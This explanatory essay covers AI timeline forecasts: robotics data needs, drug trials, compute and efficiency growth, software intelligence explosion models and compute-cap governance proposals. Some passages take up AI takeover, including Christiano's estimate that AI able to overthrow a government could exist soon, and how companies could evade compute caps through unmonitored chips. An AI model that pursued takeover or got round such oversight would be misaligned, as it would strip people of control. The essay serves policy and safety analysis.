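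For household robots, the date depends heavily on the first step. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil predicts that by 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Building a robot that can tidy any kitchen without supervision is much harder. It requires varied data, a good model, hands that can feel what they hold, and hardware that a family can afford. Data is probably the scarcest of these. At Xiaomi's rate of improvement, 99% success in unfamiliar places would take about 1,600 times as much data as Generalist AI had in April 2026, or between 10 and 11 doublings. Generalist AI will have enough in 2030 if its data doubles every five months, but not until late 2036 if it doubles once a year. The calculation extrapolates Xiaomi's curve very far, so it is more useful for showing how much the growth rate matters than for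 predicting a year. Touch, durability and price could each delay the robot further.

New medicines need ideas, laboratory tests, patients and regulators' approval, and the scarcest input is testing time. If the ten-year drug project described earlier starts in January 2027 and thinking is ten times as fast, the drug arrives in spring 2034. If tests also take half as long, it arrives in late 2030. Anyone forecasting new medicines should therefore study trials more closely than chips. Once trials are short, the supply of volunteers or drug factories could become the limit.

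### How much the growth rates matter

Small changes in assumed growth rates can move a forecast date by years, even for AI research alone. Suppose, for illustration, that training compute grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 7.5-fold a year, or about 56-fold in two years. If training compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year, or about 20-fold in two years.

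That second figure is based on efficiency improving at its old pace despite fewer new chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead models a world in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. That requires efficiency gains to slow in step with compute. On a logarithmic scale, growth of 1.5-fold a year is 44% as fast as growth of 2.5-fold. Slowing efficiency gains by the same proportion reduces them from 3-fold to 1.63-fold a year.

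| Compute, growth per year | Efficiency, growth per year | Effective compute after two years | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 56-fold | 3.4 years |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 20-fold | 4.6 years |
| 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 9-fold | 6.3 years |
| 1.5-fold | 1.63-fold | 6-fold | 7.7 years |
| 1.5-fold | 10-fold | 225-fold | 2.6 years |

The slowdown in chip growth delays a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute by just over a year if efficiency growth is unaffected, and by more than four years if efficiency growth slows too. The last row assumes that efficiency grows 10-fold a year, the highest estimate of recent growth that Cunningham and colleagues list. Their other estimates include 3-fold a year for pretraining alone and 3.5-fold for all methods together. At 10-fold a year, effective compute would grow faster even with the chip slowdown than it does in the first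 row without it. A forecaster who knew exactly how many chips companies would buy could therefore still be wrong by several years because of uncertainty about efficiency.

### What forecasters disagree about

Davidson and Thomas Houlden use a model of this kind in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), with the number of chips fixed. They start from AI that can replace each researcher at a lab with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour. They estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would then produce more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that they would produce more than ten years of progress in that time. Three years of progress at the recent rate means a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute.

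Their result depends mainly on three estimates:

- **The initial speed-up.** Software progress becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They assume that software has recently supplied half of all AI progress, so an eightfold speed-up gives four years of total progress in a year if the pace merely holds.
- **The returns to research.** This is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if it is above 1. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
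- **The room left for improvement.** They put this at between a million-fold and 10^16-fold, and describe it as largely guesswork.

Davidson and Houlden reach their median of 1.2 by adjusting an estimate of 1.4 from historical data on computer vision. They double the estimate because better training methods make AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper to run, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after pretraining. They reduce it to 3 because experiment compute no longer grows, to 1.7 because researchers no longer get larger systems to design methods for, and to 1.2 because returns should fall as software approaches its limits. Each step is reasonable, but without the doubling the result would be below 1, and progress would slow after the initial jump.

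They also assume that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 1. If it were 0.5, with equal weights, even 900 times as much labour would not quite double the speed of progress. That is below their entire range for the initial speed-up.

Erdil is more doubtful. In the November 2026 debate, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, and his median date for full automation was 2040. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the same chance above 50%. Some of the gap between Erdil's 20% and Davidson and Houlden's 60% arises because their 60% applies only once AI can do all of a lab's research, and they don't say when that will be. Someone who accepted their 60% and gave such AI a 40% chance of arriving in time would put the overall chance at 24%.

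The remaining disagreement is about compute. Davidson and Houlden report that Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion could improve algorithms more than about tenfold. Davidson and Houlden's own model predicts an improvement of several factors of ten. The two pairs disagree about how far AI labour can replace experiments. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled does not settle this, because Anthropic was also adding chips.

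Patel's timelines shortened for a different reason. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November, Patel expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. This is mainly because AI has progressed rapidly in fields where a computer can check the answers, and because of what that progress implies for AI research. The comparison with mathematics is only partly convincing. A lab can score a new training method automatically, but this may take days on hundreds of chips, whereas Lean can often check a proof in minutes.

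Patel's date for every other field also requires that skills learned in a data centre be enough for work outside it, or that AI find ways to learn the outside work quickly. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still leave people with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. He gives a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. Reed, who thinks most work isn't captured in the written record, would disagree that training inside a data centre is enough. Evidence on whether it is enough would come from skills such as selling or nursing, because AI research happens mostly on computers.

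### How older forecasts turned out

The best-known forecast based on compute is a draft report, usually called Bio Anchors, that Cotra published in 2020 while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To estimate how much compute training such a system would take, Cotra used several biological comparisons, including the computation a brain performs while a person grows up and the computation performed by all nervous systems during evolution. She then projected when better chips, better algorithms and larger budgets would make a training run of that size affordable. Her median date was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

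The rate of algorithmic progress Cotra assumed now looks much too slow. She expected the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year, the compute needed halves in under eight months. Over six years, her assumption gives a 4- to 8-fold gain in efficiency, while the faster rate gives about 700-fold. By November 2026, she was writing that a naive extrapolation from Anthropic's acceleration implies superintelligence within a year.

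Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* points out a different simplification, which a later model by Davidson shares. Both models place every AI system on a single scale of effective compute and assume that more effective compute means more intelligence. This works fairly well for predicting that AI will improve, but it can't explain why AI was solving famous mathematical problems before it could reliably tidy a kitchen, because that also depends on data and feedback.

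Other forecasts were too pessimistic about compute itself. In January 2022, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that growth in the compute used for the largest models would soon slow because of cost and a limited supply of chips, and might already be slowing. It reported a 600,000-fold increase between a 2012 model and a 2020 model, or about 5.3-fold a year. Training compute for leading language models has since grown about fivefold a year. Both of CSET's reasons were sound, but companies were willing to spend far more than before.

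Recent models can be just as sensitive to a single assumption. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, predicted fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the change came from expecting AI to speed up research less before full automation. Less than a year later, METR found that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Forecasters had also considered large accelerations unlikely. In a small METR study from August 2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and people with a strong forecasting record gave 8%. Anthropic's doubling is below that threshold, but it came three years before 2029.

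### Slowing AI by capping research compute

If compute limits AI research, governments or companies could slow progress by restricting compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, also of the AI Futures Project, make a detailed proposal to cap the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

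Companies would log and classify every job on their chips and publish the totals, which independent auditors would check. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 66% of its compute to improve capabilities, including 2% from customer traffic that it later trains on. After the change, it uses 20% for this, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company keeps its chips and can earn money from them.

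The cap should have an effect even if labour is a good substitute for experiments, because automated researchers also need chips. By a rough calculation, a one-year delay is plausible. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By the same rule, cutting the share from 66% to 15% would slow it by a factor of about 2.8, so an explosion that would have taken seven months would take about 20.

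However, the cap limits a share of a growing total. If a company's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, 15% of it will match the original 66% after about 19 months. To keep research compute at its reduced level, a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap. AI Futures Project's earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, acknowledges that most of the delay from a constant share comes while AI is still fairly weak. Extra time is more valuable later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI could help more with safety research.

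Companies could also evade the cap. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any limit on research inputs fails if a company can do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Classifying the work is also hard, since an experiment on how models reason may help with both safety and capability. Dean and Larsen (2026) concede in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the longer version of the proposal, that their basic checks are not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

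Companies under the cap would still own their chips, so progress could speed up sharply if the cap ended. Forethought makes this objection to a related plan, in which the United States and China pause software progress but keep building data centres. With 100 times as much compute, an intelligence explosion that would have lasted a year could take about two weeks. A cap that applied only in the United States might also help China catch up. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) replies that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, which gives it room to slow down. It also considers what would happen if export controls failed or China pooled its chips.

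Other rules might do better than the cap in some respects. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare the cap with a deployment lag, which would let companies use only models older than a set number of months for AI research. They consider the cap about as good or slightly better, but would prefer to combine the two, because the cap acts at once and the lag has more effect in the long run.

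Delay may also not be the most efficient way to reduce risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. If development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early reduces the chance to 51% without delaying any new capability. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. These results assume that extra compute for safety research greatly reduces risk, an effect nobody has measured well.

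Larsen and Dean say they published quickly and are not very confident in any detail. They also think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more lasting.

### Common errors

One mistake is to use a single limit for every field. Someone who assumes that chips are the main limit everywhere will predict new medicines too early, because more chips do not make patients respond faster. Assuming that AI can't advance without robots would have led a forecaster to predict 2026's results in mathematics far too late.

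A forecast can also go wrong by relying on old robot results. One that starts from RT-2's results in 2023 leaves out three years of progress, including GEN-1's near-perfect scores on tasks it had been trained on. The newest results can make robots look more capable than they are, since companies choose which tasks to show.

People also mistake slow adoption for lack of ability. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel agrees that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive, so part of what the reader sees is a real limit. But a company may also get little from AI because it hasn't given the model access to its files or changed how its staff work. Telling the two apart requires giving the best available model everything an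 employee would have and seeing whether it can do the job.

A capability can therefore arrive long before its effects. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes recursive self-improvement seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. This is compatible with Patel's date of 2030, because Patel forecasts AI's capabilities and Narayanan forecasts its effect on jobs.
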